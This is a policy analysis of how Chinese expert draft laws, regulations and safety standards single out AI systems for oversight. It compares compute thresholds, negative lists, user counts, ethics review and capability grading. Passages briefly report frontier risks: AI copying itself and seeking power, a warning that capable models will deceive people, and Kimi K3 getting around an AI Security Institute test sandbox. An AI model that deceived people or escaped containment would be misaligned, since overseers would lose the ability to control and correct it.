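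Han's essay helps to explain why a draft law could include a measure of the model itself when the existing rules had none. According to Han, the rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI cover *services* because the CAC's remit is limited. A national law would not have this limit, and Han wants it to cover the whole chain from development to use. If Han is right about the CAC's remit, a legislature regulating development would have more reason than the CAC to ask how much compute a developer has used.

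Fear of the most advanced models seems to have played little part. Yang Jianjun argues for stricter duties on critical AI for the sake of safety, but none of the essays connects Article 50 with weapons or loss of human control. Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue, a co-author who was not one of the drafters, go further and argue that the risks of AI had become fairly stable and familiar, and that even stronger systems such as Sora and Claude had not produced effects far beyond what lawmakers had imagined.

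### The report that China's government was looking at compute

In 2024 a news story carried by SecurityWeek said that China's government had "looked at measuring computing power" to decide which AI systems need safeguards. The claim is a single sentence that names no agency, official or document.

It is probably based on the scholars' draft. The story quotes Hooker's essay, published that July, which lists "ongoing legislation in China" among the policies that compute thresholds have influenced. Hooker cites CSET's translation of the draft as the source for this. The reporter may have had another source, but the story doesn't mention one.

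English-language sources have been unclear about the draft's status. CSET calls it "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law" in its cover note, though it adds that the text had circulated among legal scholars. Heim and Koessler call it an early draft of a Chinese AI law. The confusion is understandable, because the State Council did have an AI law on its legislative plan at the time. Pistillo and Villalobos more accurately write that "a group of influential scholars" had advocated compute thresholds in China.

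None of these works cites a government document that proposes a compute test. The closest link to the government is Cheng's employer, CAICT, but the draft is credited to an expert group, not to CAICT or the ministry. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that Chinese scholars proposed compute as one of several criteria in 2024. Nothing cited for the news story's claim shows that the government took up the proposal.

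### Whether the criterion survived

No known later text from the group repeats or drops the compute criterion. In April 2025, MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) reported an updated academic proposal, with changes on copyright in the training of open-source foundation models, the liability of generative AI providers, and AI in medicine and finance. MLex's summary doesn't mention compute or identify the group behind the update. The 2024 scholars' draft has provisions on several of these subjects, but the update could equally have come from the group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

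By 2026 the group had become more concerned with the most advanced models. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, describes an article from China University of Political Science and Law on ten research topics in AI law. The article warns that as AI becomes more capable, its risks, including misuse and loss of control, change from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme". It calls for technical safety standards for frontier AI, early warning, emergency procedures, accountability for extreme risks and supervision throughout a model's life cycle.

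This is a marked change from the 2024 essays, but the article is a research agenda and doesn't replace Article 50. The newsletter's account of the article includes no compute criterion. Supervision over the whole life cycle would have to begin before launch, so the group would need a way to pick out models during development. It could use compute or periodic tests of a model's abilities during training.

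The newsletter also reports that the university has brought in experts from outside its core drafting group, many of whom helped write the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' draft. If the two groups produce a common text, its trigger could come from either draft.

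## Expert draft laws that used other criteria

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institute, proposed an AI law seven months before the draft that named compute. Its Model AI Law would require a permit before anyone develops certain kinds of AI. Regulators would choose those kinds by their importance and the harm they could cause, not by how much compute a developer used.

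Zhou Hui, an internet law specialist at the academy, led the drafting. The group released version 1.0 on 15 August 2023, the day the Generative AI Measures took effect. The full text is in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), which Concordia AI translated.

### Permits and filing in version 1.0

Article 23 divides all AI products and services into two groups. A new national AI office would draw up a "negative list". Anything on the list would need a permit, and everything else would only need filing. In deciding what to list, the office would consider:

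- how important the AI is to economic and social development
- how much harm could follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally obtained or used it

The harm could be to national security, the public interest, economic order, or the rights of people and organisations. A small model that controls a dam could easily meet both criteria. The second criterion covers attacks on a system and illegal uses of it, but it doesn't mention accidents or a system acting outside its developer's control.

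Under Article 24 of the CASS draft, a developer would need the permit before starting research and development on listed AI. Neither the EU nor California requires permission to train a model, so for listed AI the draft is stricter than their compute-threshold rules. The office would check the documents within ten working days and decide within 45 days, with a possible extension of ten. Working without a permit could cost a company up to 4% of its previous year's revenue.

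The conditions in Article 25 concern the company more than the model. The applicant must be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It also needs specialist staff, systems for quality control and ethics review, an emergency plan, and suitable premises and funding. Article 26 also requires a security assessment report, but a developer that applies before starting work has no model to assess.

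None of these conditions refers to training compute or test results. Article 29 comes closest to a capability criterion, since it requires permit holders to reapply if technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users change the risks. A much more capable successor to a listed model might therefore need a new permit, though the draft provides no way to measure the change.

For AI that isn't on the list, Article 44 requires the provider to file within ten working days of launch. The authorities then have 30 working days to issue a filing number if the documents are complete. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms set the same deadlines, but the draft drops their public-opinion test. It also defines a provider as anyone who offers AI commercially or to the public. A company that sells fault-prediction software to factories would therefore have to file, which the existing rules on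 public services don't require.

### Foundation models in version 1.0

Article 43 gives developers of foundation models six special duties:

1. Set up a system for managing security risks.
2. Set up systems for managing the model and its data.
3. Write fair rules for those who use the model, and don't abuse a dominant market position.
4. Help other developers and providers meet their own duties.
5. Stop serving those who seriously break the law.
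6. Create an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development, and publish a social responsibility report every year.

Several of these duties resemble those in Article 58 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, which also requires an outside supervisory body, fair rules for other businesses and action against serious offenders. However, Article 58 applies only to internet platforms with very large numbers of users and complex businesses.

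The draft doesn't define a foundation model or set a minimum size for one, so under Article 43 a university's small language model could need its own board of outside supervisors. Compute appears only in Articles 10 and 16, which promote computing centres and shared resources.

Zhou Hui's later article *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* (2024) discusses how the companies behind foundation models should manage risk. It describes these models as trained on massive amounts of data and able to handle a wide range of tasks, but gives no numerical threshold to distinguish them from other models. It does mention that developers lack enough compute for safety testing.

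### How the draft reaches development

Unlike the Generative AI Measures, version 1.0 would cover a laboratory that keeps a very large model to itself, because its Article 2 applies to research and development as well as services. The laboratory would have to manage risks throughout development and test the model's security before using it. If the model counted as a foundation model, the six special duties would apply too.

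The authorities might still not know that the model existed, because only providers have to file and the laboratory provides nothing to anyone else. The laboratory would need to contact the AI office in advance only if its project were on the negative list.

A list of products and services suits AI with a known purpose, such as a system for controlling a power grid. General models are harder to list because they have no single use when training begins. Officials would have to describe them by a feature known in advance, such as the training data, the intended abilities or the planned compute. Article 23 wouldn't stop the office from listing all training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but the draft doesn't suggest it.

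Another difficulty is that the Chinese text defines developers as people and organisations that engage *only* (仅) in research and development. Read literally, this would exclude DeepSeek, which also runs a chatbot. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, since Article 43 assumes that foundation-model developers serve other companies. The English translation hides the problem by moving the word "only".

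### Objections to the permit system

Five specialists commented on version 1.0 in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (Webster, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a DigiChina forum. Mingli Shi warned that a long, broad or vague negative list could still hold back the technology, and that the draft lacked criteria for drawing it up. Article 23 does contain criteria, but they are so general that they could justify listing almost any important system or almost none.

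Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer, expected overlapping procedures to cause trouble. Companies already had to carry out security assessments and file algorithms under other rules, and the draft didn't specify how its requirements would fit with these.

Qiheng Chen welcomed the draft's separate duties for developers and providers, which the Generative AI Measures had largely combined. But Chen objected that the draft treated open-source models like any others, even though their developers may be researchers who lack the resources for continuing compliance work.

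Jason Zhou of Concordia AI was more positive about the foundation-model duties. Zhou saw these duties and the provisions on human control as a sign that Chinese experts were moving closer to international views on frontier risk. The provisions only partly support this view. They call for supervision and the ability to intervene, but they don't require tests for dangerous abilities, and they apply equally to weak and strong foundation models.

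Wang Jun, one of the drafters, had defended the law by arguing that clear obligations "can significantly improve the business environment". Johanna Costigan quotes the remark in the forum.

Zhou Hui gave a fuller defence the following year in Yang, Zhang and colleagues' collection of essays on AI legislation. The drafters had considered and rejected the EU's approach of sorting AI into grades of risk, because AI changes quickly and unclear grades would make it harder for companies to plan and raise their costs. With a negative list, a company could look up whether it needed a permit.

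This is a reasonable answer to Shi's objection, as long as the list's entries are precise. Version 1.0 would require the office to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect. But the office could add entries later, and the draft has no transitional rule for projects already under way when their products are added.

### Version 2.0 and the number of users

The group revised the draft in September 2023 and released *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) the following April. Its drafters, who included government advisers on AI legislation, came from one company and 20 academies and universities, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024).

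Version 2.0 keeps the permits for listed AI but greatly narrows the filing duty. According to Zhou Hui, a provider of unlisted AI has to file only when its service reaches a certain number of users, and organisations that only carry out research and development don't have to file. Zhou gives no figure for the threshold.

The group therefore adopted a numerical trigger based on users instead of compute. Zhou describes this kind of filing as supervision after the fact and reserves prior approval for the negative list.

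The table compares the procedures in the two versions with current practice. Unless otherwise noted, the entries apply to AI that isn't on the negative list.

| Case | Current rules | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New public chatbot with 2,000 users | Filing or registration before launch, in practice | Filing within ten working days of launch | No filing if 2,000 is below the threshold |
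| Fault-prediction software sold to factories | No filing | Filing within ten working days of launch | Filing only if it has enough users |
| Model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP used only by its developer | No filing | No filing | No filing |
| The same model, if its development is on the negative list | No such list | Permit before development | Permit before development |

In *The making of an Artificial Intelligence Law*, an interview the European Chinese Law Research Hub published in 2024, the drafters said version 2.0 would set stronger duties for both listed AI and foundation models. Their criteria for the list were still importance and potential harm, now including harm to social stability and the environment. Neither the interview nor Zhou's essay mentions a compute threshold or a capability test.

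Zhou's essay also suggests relaxing companies' duties to protect personal information while they develop foundation models. This could make training data easier to obtain, and it shows that the group wanted to encourage these models as well as supervise them.

Several changes address the criticism of version 1.0. Governments would offer tax incentives for open-source AI and buy products that meet national standards. Someone who shares a piece of AI code free of charge would not be liable for damage if they had clearly disclosed its functions and security risks. The provider of a complete open-source AI system could reduce or avoid liability by showing that it had strict governance in place. A company that disagreed with a permit decision could ask for an administrative review or go to court.

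### Version 3.0

*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest known version. That version keeps the negative list, with permits for some AI and registration for the rest. It adds protection for whistleblowers, rights for users, and more help for small and medium-sized companies. Lawmakers would also have to check whether new and existing rules still suited the technology.

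The drafters call the system "risk-calibrated", but their description doesn't mention compute, model size or dangerous capabilities. It focuses more on liability, with a "safe harbor" to protect generative AI companies in some cases where it is unclear who or what caused the harm.

This detail probably identifies the updated academic proposal that MLex reported in April 2025, two months before the date on version 3.0. That proposal also strengthened the safe harbour for generative AI providers. If it was an early form of version 3.0, it isn't evidence of whether the scholars' draft kept its compute criterion.

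Wang and colleagues describe the CASS approach as centralised and precautionary, and the scholars' draft as more flexible. All five names also appear on the list of drafters for version 3.0 of the CASS draft, so they were probably describing their own project. That makes their description of it as the more restrictive of the two easier to believe.

### The Nanjing University proposal and later drafts

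Other universities published drafts in 2026, when official legislative plans called for comprehensive AI legislation, according to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). On 9 April, scholars at Nanjing University released an "AI Basic Law 1.0", which Concordia AI's newsletter summarises in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

The Nanjing draft is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the earlier proposals. It sets out general principles and leaves the details to later regulations. Its lead author, Chen Kun, had previously argued for a basic law and three separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. A compute threshold would fit more naturally in the risk statute than in the basic law.

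Article 25 bans certain uses of AI, including terrorism, harm to national security, manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance. Article 26 treats other activities as high-risk, most of them because of where people use the AI or whom it affects, as in courts, hospitals, schools and critical infrastructure.

The last branch of Article 26 covers AI that may cause systemic risk because it can make decisions automatically, produce synthetic media, spread content widely or across borders, or mobilise people. This is a capability criterion, but it mostly concerns the power to spread content and influence large numbers of people. The reference to "social mobilization" repeats part of the existing public-opinion test.

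An advanced chatbot could fall under this branch because it can produce synthetic media on a large scale, but so could a much weaker image generator with a large audience. The newsletter's summary mentions no separate category for the most advanced models and no criterion for skill at cyberattacks or the ability to escape human control. The ban on terrorist uses would apply to someone who used a model to build a weapon, but it wouldn't help officials identify in advance which models could assist with this.

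Articles 29 to 36 of the Nanjing draft would set separate duties for developers, providers, deployers and users. The draft therefore covers more than services offered to the public, as the CASS draft does, although the newsletter describes no permit system in it.

In October 2026 Zhejiang University's law school and three affiliated institutes published another draft. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) said the draft responded to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on smaller firms.

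## Rules on AI companions and on research ethics

Version 2.0 of the CASS draft only proposed a user threshold, but Chinese regulators adopted a binding one in 2026. On 10 April the CAC and four other agencies issued measures that require a safety assessment for AI companions once they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The same month, the industry ministry and nine other bodies published ethics review measures for organisations that develop AI, whether or not they offer it to the public.

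Chinese regulators are therefore willing to include numbers in AI rules and to regulate research. But the numbers are user counts, and the research duties depend on how a project might affect people and society. Neither set of measures refers to training compute.

### Which services count as companions

The companion measures took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuous emotional interaction to the public in mainland China. The rules exclude customer service bots, work assistants and teaching tools that don't involve such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that internal use and research are probably excluded too, because neither serves the public.

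The CAC's December 2025 draft was broader, since it did not require the emotional interaction to be continuous. Concordia AI's newsletter describes the final version as easier on industry overall but stricter about children. For example, a human no longer has to take over a conversation when a user talks about suicide, though the provider must still intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.

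The draft contained no fines of its own, but the final text allows fines of up to 100,000 yuan for serious cases and up to 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. By contrast, the draft of the Generative AI Measures included fines, which the final text removed.

### When a provider has to carry out an assessment

The user figures are the same in the CAC's draft and in the final text, which the law firm City-Yuwa published in Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

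| Trigger | December 2025 draft (Art. 21) | Final text (Art. 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Launching a companion service or adding related functions | Same |
| Technical change | New technology that changes the service in a major way | Same |
| Users | 1 million registered or 100,000 active each month | Same |
| Risk | Possible effects on national security, the public interest or people's rights, or a lack of safety measures | Safety risks that may affect national security, the public interest and similar matters |
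| Other cases | Set by the CAC | Set by the CAC and other agencies |
| Official request | – | Notice from a provincial CAC office or the national CAC |

Launching a service triggers an assessment, so the user threshold does not exempt small services. A companion app that opens with 2,000 users needs one assessment at launch and another when it reaches 100,000 monthly users. By contrast, the user threshold in the CASS draft and California's compute threshold exempt those below them.

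The threshold mainly applies to services that grow after launch. It also seems to cover apps that were already popular when the measures took effect and had launched too early for their launch to trigger an assessment. Unlike the growth trigger in the CAC's 2018 provisions, it is a specific number, and it applies whether or not growth changes the service's power to influence opinion or mobilise people.

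Article 22 sets no deadline for the assessment after a service crosses the threshold. It also has no rule for counting users when a companion is one feature of a larger app. If everyone with an account on a general chatbot counts, adding a virtual friend could put the provider over the threshold on the first day.

The provider sends its report to the provincial CAC office, which reviews these reports in writing every year and can inspect the company. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing. Article 26 requires providers to file their algorithms under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, under which the duty to file depends on the public-opinion test. Latham & Watkins reads this to mean that a provider must file only if those rules already require it. Article 26 could also mean that every companion service must file.

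### What a user count measures

Suppose a companion app runs on DeepSeek-V3 and has 90,000 monthly users. If it gains another 10,000, it reaches the user threshold and the provider needs a new assessment, even though the model and its training compute haven't changed. If the app instead stays at 90,000 users and switches to a model trained with ten times the compute, the provider needs an assessment only if the switch changes the service in a major way.

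The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2025), commenting on the draft, thought the user figures were easy to apply but that "major change" and effects on national security were open to interpretation. A provider can count its active users from its own records, but it may find it much harder to decide whether a new model amounts to a "major change" in the service.

Counting users also suits the harms that the measures address. *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026), by Xin Yanyan of a research centre on AI governance at Fudan University, traces these harms to users confiding in a chatbot over a long period. The company collects their private thoughts, the chatbot learns how to keep them talking, and people who are already lonely may lose the corrective influence of other relationships. Xin does not discuss the thresholds, but on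 this account a small model with many devoted users could do more harm than a very large one with few users.

The threshold is based on the number of users and doesn't measure how deeply a service affects them. An app that 100,000 people open once a month crosses it, while one that 20,000 people use for three hours a day does not. Other provisions deal with heavy use by requiring the assessment to cover users' ages and how long they use the service, and by requiring the provider to remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use.

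A user count is a poor way to identify powerful models, because it is unknown before launch and does not show what a model can do.

### Who must set up an ethics committee

The Generative AI Measures exempt development that offers no service to the public, but China's research ethics rules can still apply to it. General rules on science ethics have covered AI research since 1 December 2023. The new AI ethics measures, dated 20 March 2026 and published on 2 April, adapt those rules to AI. They apply to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development.

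Article 9 requires universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies working on AI to set up an ethics committee. The draft had required this only "where conditions permit", according to Concordia AI's newsletter, but the final text drops those words.

Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which includes a full translation, interprets Article 9 as applying to every such organisation engaged in AI development. The duty is probably narrower, because Article 9 refers to Article 4 of the 2023 rules, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）*, which requires a committee only if an organisation's research involves ethically sensitive fields. An organisation without a suitable committee can pay an outside service centre to review its projects, so a start-up may not need its own committee.

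The person in charge of a project applies to the committee with a plan and a risk assessment. The plan must describe the algorithms, data sources, testing methods, intended products and expected users. At least five members attend an ordinary review meeting, and the committee normally decides within 30 days. It considers:

- benefits to people and society
- fairness
- whether the system is reliable and users can control it
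- transparency
- whether records make it possible to trace responsibility
- privacy

The committee can reject a project or require changes. It must also review approved projects again, normally at least once a year, and can suspend or end them if the risks change. These are real powers over development, but the first body to exercise them is a committee that the developer has set up or a centre that it has hired.

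### Which projects need outside experts

Three kinds of project need a second review by outside experts. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2026), in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展*, its explanation of the measures, lists them as the development of:

1. systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, or life and health
2. algorithm models, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness
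3. highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health

The list therefore includes opinion-mobilising systems, as the 2023 rules did. Those rules named seven types of research for outside review, according to Jiang (2023) in the South China Morning Post. CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, describes one type as AI models that can manipulate public opinion. The others included human germ-cell engineering and invasive brain-computer interfaces.

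The wording resembles the public-opinion test for filing, which a service meets if it has public-opinion attributes *or* can mobilise people. But the ethics list joins mobilising opinion *and* guiding social consciousness, so read literally, a system needs both abilities. In a note for Han Kun, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) suggest large-scale virtual presenters and AI opinion leaders as likely examples. They also think a companion robot could fall into the first category because of its effect on emotions.

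Provincial authorities organise most expert reviews, while central ministries handle those for central state-owned companies and institutions directly under central bodies. The experts have 30 days to respond, and the organisation's committee or service centre then makes the final decision. The organisation must also register the project on a national platform and report on it every year. Follow-up reviews take place at least every six months instead of every twelve.

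Article 26 exempts AI from the expert review if it already needs registration, filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, and if that procedure includes ethics requirements. The ministry presents the exemption as a way to reduce companies' workload. It could cover most public chatbots, if regulators accept that filing checks ethics as well as content.

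The exemption is harder to apply because ethics review is supposed to come before a project goes ahead, whereas a company files when it has a service to launch. Article 26 doesn't specify whether a developer can rely on a filing it has not yet made.

### The private model under ethics review

The ethics measures could apply to a model that the filing rules don't cover. The hypothetical laboratory that keeps its 2 × 10^26 FLOP model private doesn't have to file, but it would still need an ethics review if the project posed one of the risks in Article 2. It could not use the exemption in Article 26 because it would have no filing to rely on.

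It is less certain that outside experts would see the project. The list covers the *development* of systems able to mobilise opinion, so a capable language model might qualify before anyone outside the laboratory could use it. The laboratory could argue that a private system does not mobilise opinion. If the model were designed to control machinery or make medical decisions without human approval, the entry on autonomous systems would fit better. A model that was just very good at writing software or finding security flaws would not clearly match any of the three entries.

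If the project were on the list, the authorities would learn about it from the application for expert review and the national register. Otherwise the laboratory's own committee might be the only body to examine it. A project with a thousandth of the compute would go through the same steps.

### Compute, parameters and capability in the two texts

Neither final text mentions training compute or a model's parameter count. The companion measures come closest in Article 6, which says the state supports independent innovation in algorithms, frameworks and chips. The CAC's draft had no such clause. Like the Generative AI Measures, the companion measures treat hardware as something to promote.

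The rules on AI companions and on research ethics both mention capability. The companion measures require the provider to have "safety capabilities", such as the ability to warn users about dependence, and to assess the safety of synthetic data that it uses to improve a model's key capabilities. These clauses refer to what the provider must be able to do or is trying to improve, and they do not give providers of more capable models extra duties.

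The ethics list does use capability as a criterion, because the ability to mobilise opinion and a high degree of autonomy both help determine which projects need outside review. It sets no test score or other measure for either, so a committee has to judge them from the project's plan. (Some Chinese technical standards go further and grade AI applications partly by scale.)

The ethics review system is still new. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme in provinces with national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Two standards institutes also plan to write standards on risk assessment and review procedures, which could make the criteria more precise.

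The industry and science ministries can change the list of projects that need expert review as they see fit. They could add training runs above a certain amount of compute without amending the measures or waiting for an AI law.

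## Frontier risk in China's safety standards and plans for an AI law

TC260, the committee under China's internet regulator that produced the content tests for filing, has also proposed singling out AI systems by their computing power. It published its recommendations in September 2024, six months after the scholars' draft law appeared. The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) proposes registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold, for which it gives no figure, along with systems used in particular industries. These systems would need safeguards at every stage from design to maintenance.

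It is unclear whether the threshold for "computing capacity" would measure the operations used to train a model, as in the EU and California, or the power of the hardware that runs it. A threshold for reasoning would need a test, and TC260 did not name one. The framework is not binding, and the later measures on AI companions and research ethics contain no such threshold.

Frontier risk means severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. Chinese officials have discussed it more often and more bluntly since 2024, but mostly in guidance, speeches and plans that create no duties for companies.

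### Framework 2.0

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released a second version of the framework on 15 September 2025, under the guidance of the CAC. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as the work of a broad coalition that included leading universities, Alibaba and Huawei. The second version covers nearly thirty risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures.

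Companies are not legally required to follow the framework, which the CAC's announcement calls a "technical document" in the translation given by Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

TC260 warns of losing control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Jiang (2025) quotes its reasoning in the China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. Developers train models on very broad data, which may include the basics of such weapons. Some models can also retrieve documents while answering. Extremists could use this knowledge and the retrieved documents together to design and make a weapon.

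One countermeasure is to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data. That could reduce the model's knowledge, but a retrieval tool could still find the same material later. A developer would also need to test the finished model to learn whether the filtering had worked, and the content standard for filing includes no such test.

Sheehan and Singer call the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. One risk is that a flaw in an open model spreads to every product built on it. Another is that criminals can more easily train "malicious models" of their own.

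Sheehan and Singer found only one countermeasure for open models, which is to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to the next, and they consider it unsatisfying. It could help a company that adapts an open model in good faith, but it does little about criminals, who have no reason to carry out the assessment and can remove a downloaded model's safeguards.

The 2024 version of the framework already raised the possibility that AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The new version adds that this could begin with a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. It also adds preventing loss of control to the framework's governing principles.

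TC260 recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, and that developers build in "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. These controls work only if someone notices the problem in time and the system is still running where the controls can reach it. Chinese developers already have reason to worry about this, because in August 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around a test sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

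Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's main audience is domestic, although TC260 published an official English translation and presented the first version as part of China's global AI initiative. The CAC released the framework at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations a week later. Chinese standards bodies had also acted quickly on the first version. Within four months, TC260 had drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out.

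Sheehan and Singer also point out that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that priority to change. The framework shows that experts close to the regulator take frontier risk seriously, but it is weaker evidence that the regulator would delay a popular product because of that risk.

### Guidelines for AI agents

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision than chatbots. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities.

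These guidelines address more ordinary engineering problems than the framework's scenario of AI seeking power. They apply to systems that act autonomously, and the report mentions no minimum size or test score. A small agent with access to a company's payments could therefore need these controls, while a much larger model that only answers questions might not count as an agent.

### How the framework grades risk

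Framework 2.0 grades AI risks by three factors:

- the application scenario, meaning where and for what purpose people use the system
- the system's level of intelligence
- the scale of the application

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European standards project in China, lists five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

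Training compute is not among the factors. The scale is that of the application, which most naturally means how widely people use it, not how many parameters the model has. The level of intelligence is a capability criterion, but neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer describe a score or test for it or mention the threshold from the 2024 framework.

Sheehan and Singer find the grading system rather general. TC260 wanted regulators in fields such as finance and health to adapt it, so they can decide how to measure intelligence. They could use training compute as a rough measure, but the framework doesn't require this.

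### The 2026 draft standard

Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grading system into a formal standard. It published a draft on 15 July 2026, titled *Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application Security*. China Briefing, a business information service, outlines the draft.

A developer or operator first classifies an application by three attributes:

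1. its scenario, such as finance, healthcare, education or public services
2. its task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously
3. its "intelligence capabilities", meaning how capable and autonomous the system is

The developer or operator then estimates how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be. An appendix lists risks in five areas: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. The estimates lead to one of five levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major", and the highest level that applies becomes the overall level. A hospital system that poses a low risk to information but a major risk of physical harm to patients would be rated major overall.

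| Text | What it uses to pick out or grade systems | Training compute | Scale | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 (2024), registration proposal | Computing and reasoning capacities, or use in particular industries | Possibly, since "computing capacity" has no definition | No | Yes, reasoning |
| Framework 2.0 (2025) | Scenario, level of intelligence, scale of application | No | Yes, of the application | Yes, level of intelligence |
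| Draft standard (2026) | Scenario, task and intelligence capabilities, then likelihood and severity of harm | No | Not a separate factor | Yes, capability and autonomy |

The draft replaces the framework's scale factor with the type of task. The number of users could still matter if an operator considers it when estimating severity, because a fault in a popular service can harm more people. But China Briefing's outline includes no user threshold like the one in the companion measures.

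Each application gets its own grade, so a single model can have several. If one company used Kimi K3 to write advertisements and another used a model a thousandth of the size to control valves in a chemical plant, the plant's system would probably get the higher grade, because it acts autonomously and a mistake could kill people. If a hospital then used K3 to choose treatments, that use would need a separate grade.

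This approach suits accidents in a known setting. It fits a general chatbot less well, because the same service can plan a holiday for one user and answer questions about a pathogen for another. An assessor who included misuse could still give the chatbot a high grade because of a small chance of a terrible outcome. But that chance is hard to estimate, so two companies with similar models could reach different grades.

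The draft would be a recommended standard, but officials could treat it as a benchmark, as they do with the content standard for filing. China Briefing suggests that regulators might later require stricter filing, assessment or licensing for the higher grades. If they did, capability would partly determine when the stricter requirements applied, but they would still apply to applications.

It is uncertain when that might happen. China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and calls the comment period unusually long. The correct year is probably 2026, since 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the draft came out.

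### Voluntary commitments and the safety association

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* in December 2024. (AGORA's English text calls DeepSeek "DeepQuest".) Moonshot AI isn't on this first list of signatories.

The companies promise to set up safety teams, protect their data and infrastructure, disclose what their models can and cannot do, and research frontier risks. They also promise to have red-teaming experts test models before release. This testing goes further than the filing standard, which relies on fixed banks of questions.

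However, the companies set their own risk limits. The text sets no shared level of danger at which a company must stop training or hold back a model. For large models, it gives priority to testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as education, healthcare and law. It doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks. Its closest reference to loss of control is a promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and in AI with a physical body, such as robots.

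The commitments include no outside auditor and no penalty for breaking them. An outsider could check some of the promises, such as publishing a model's limitations, but would find it much harder to check how thoroughly a company had tested the model.

China also has a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in the first half of 2025. Its leaders include the policy scholar Xue Lan and the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American research institute MIRI. MIRI quotes Yao's warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

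The association gives scientists with such views a recognised place in Chinese policy, but it is not a regulator. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call its creation a pivotal moment but expect it to face substantial difficulties at home. Geopolitechs thinks the association's international role will pass to the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization.

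### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the highest-ranking text but also one of the least specific. It commits the state to supporting AI research and key technologies such as algorithms, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision.

This article also mentions computing power, as infrastructure that the state should build alongside training data. It does not mention frontier models or a threshold. Because it directs the state rather than companies, a developer cannot break it by training a dangerous model. China Briefing notes that the amendment raised penalties for breaches involving data and prohibited content, but those penalties are in other articles.

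Article 20 gives regulators a basis in national law for new rules on AI safety. An agency that wanted to require tests for dangerous capabilities could now cite the legislature's call for risk assessment, though it would still have to write the rule.

### The planned AI law

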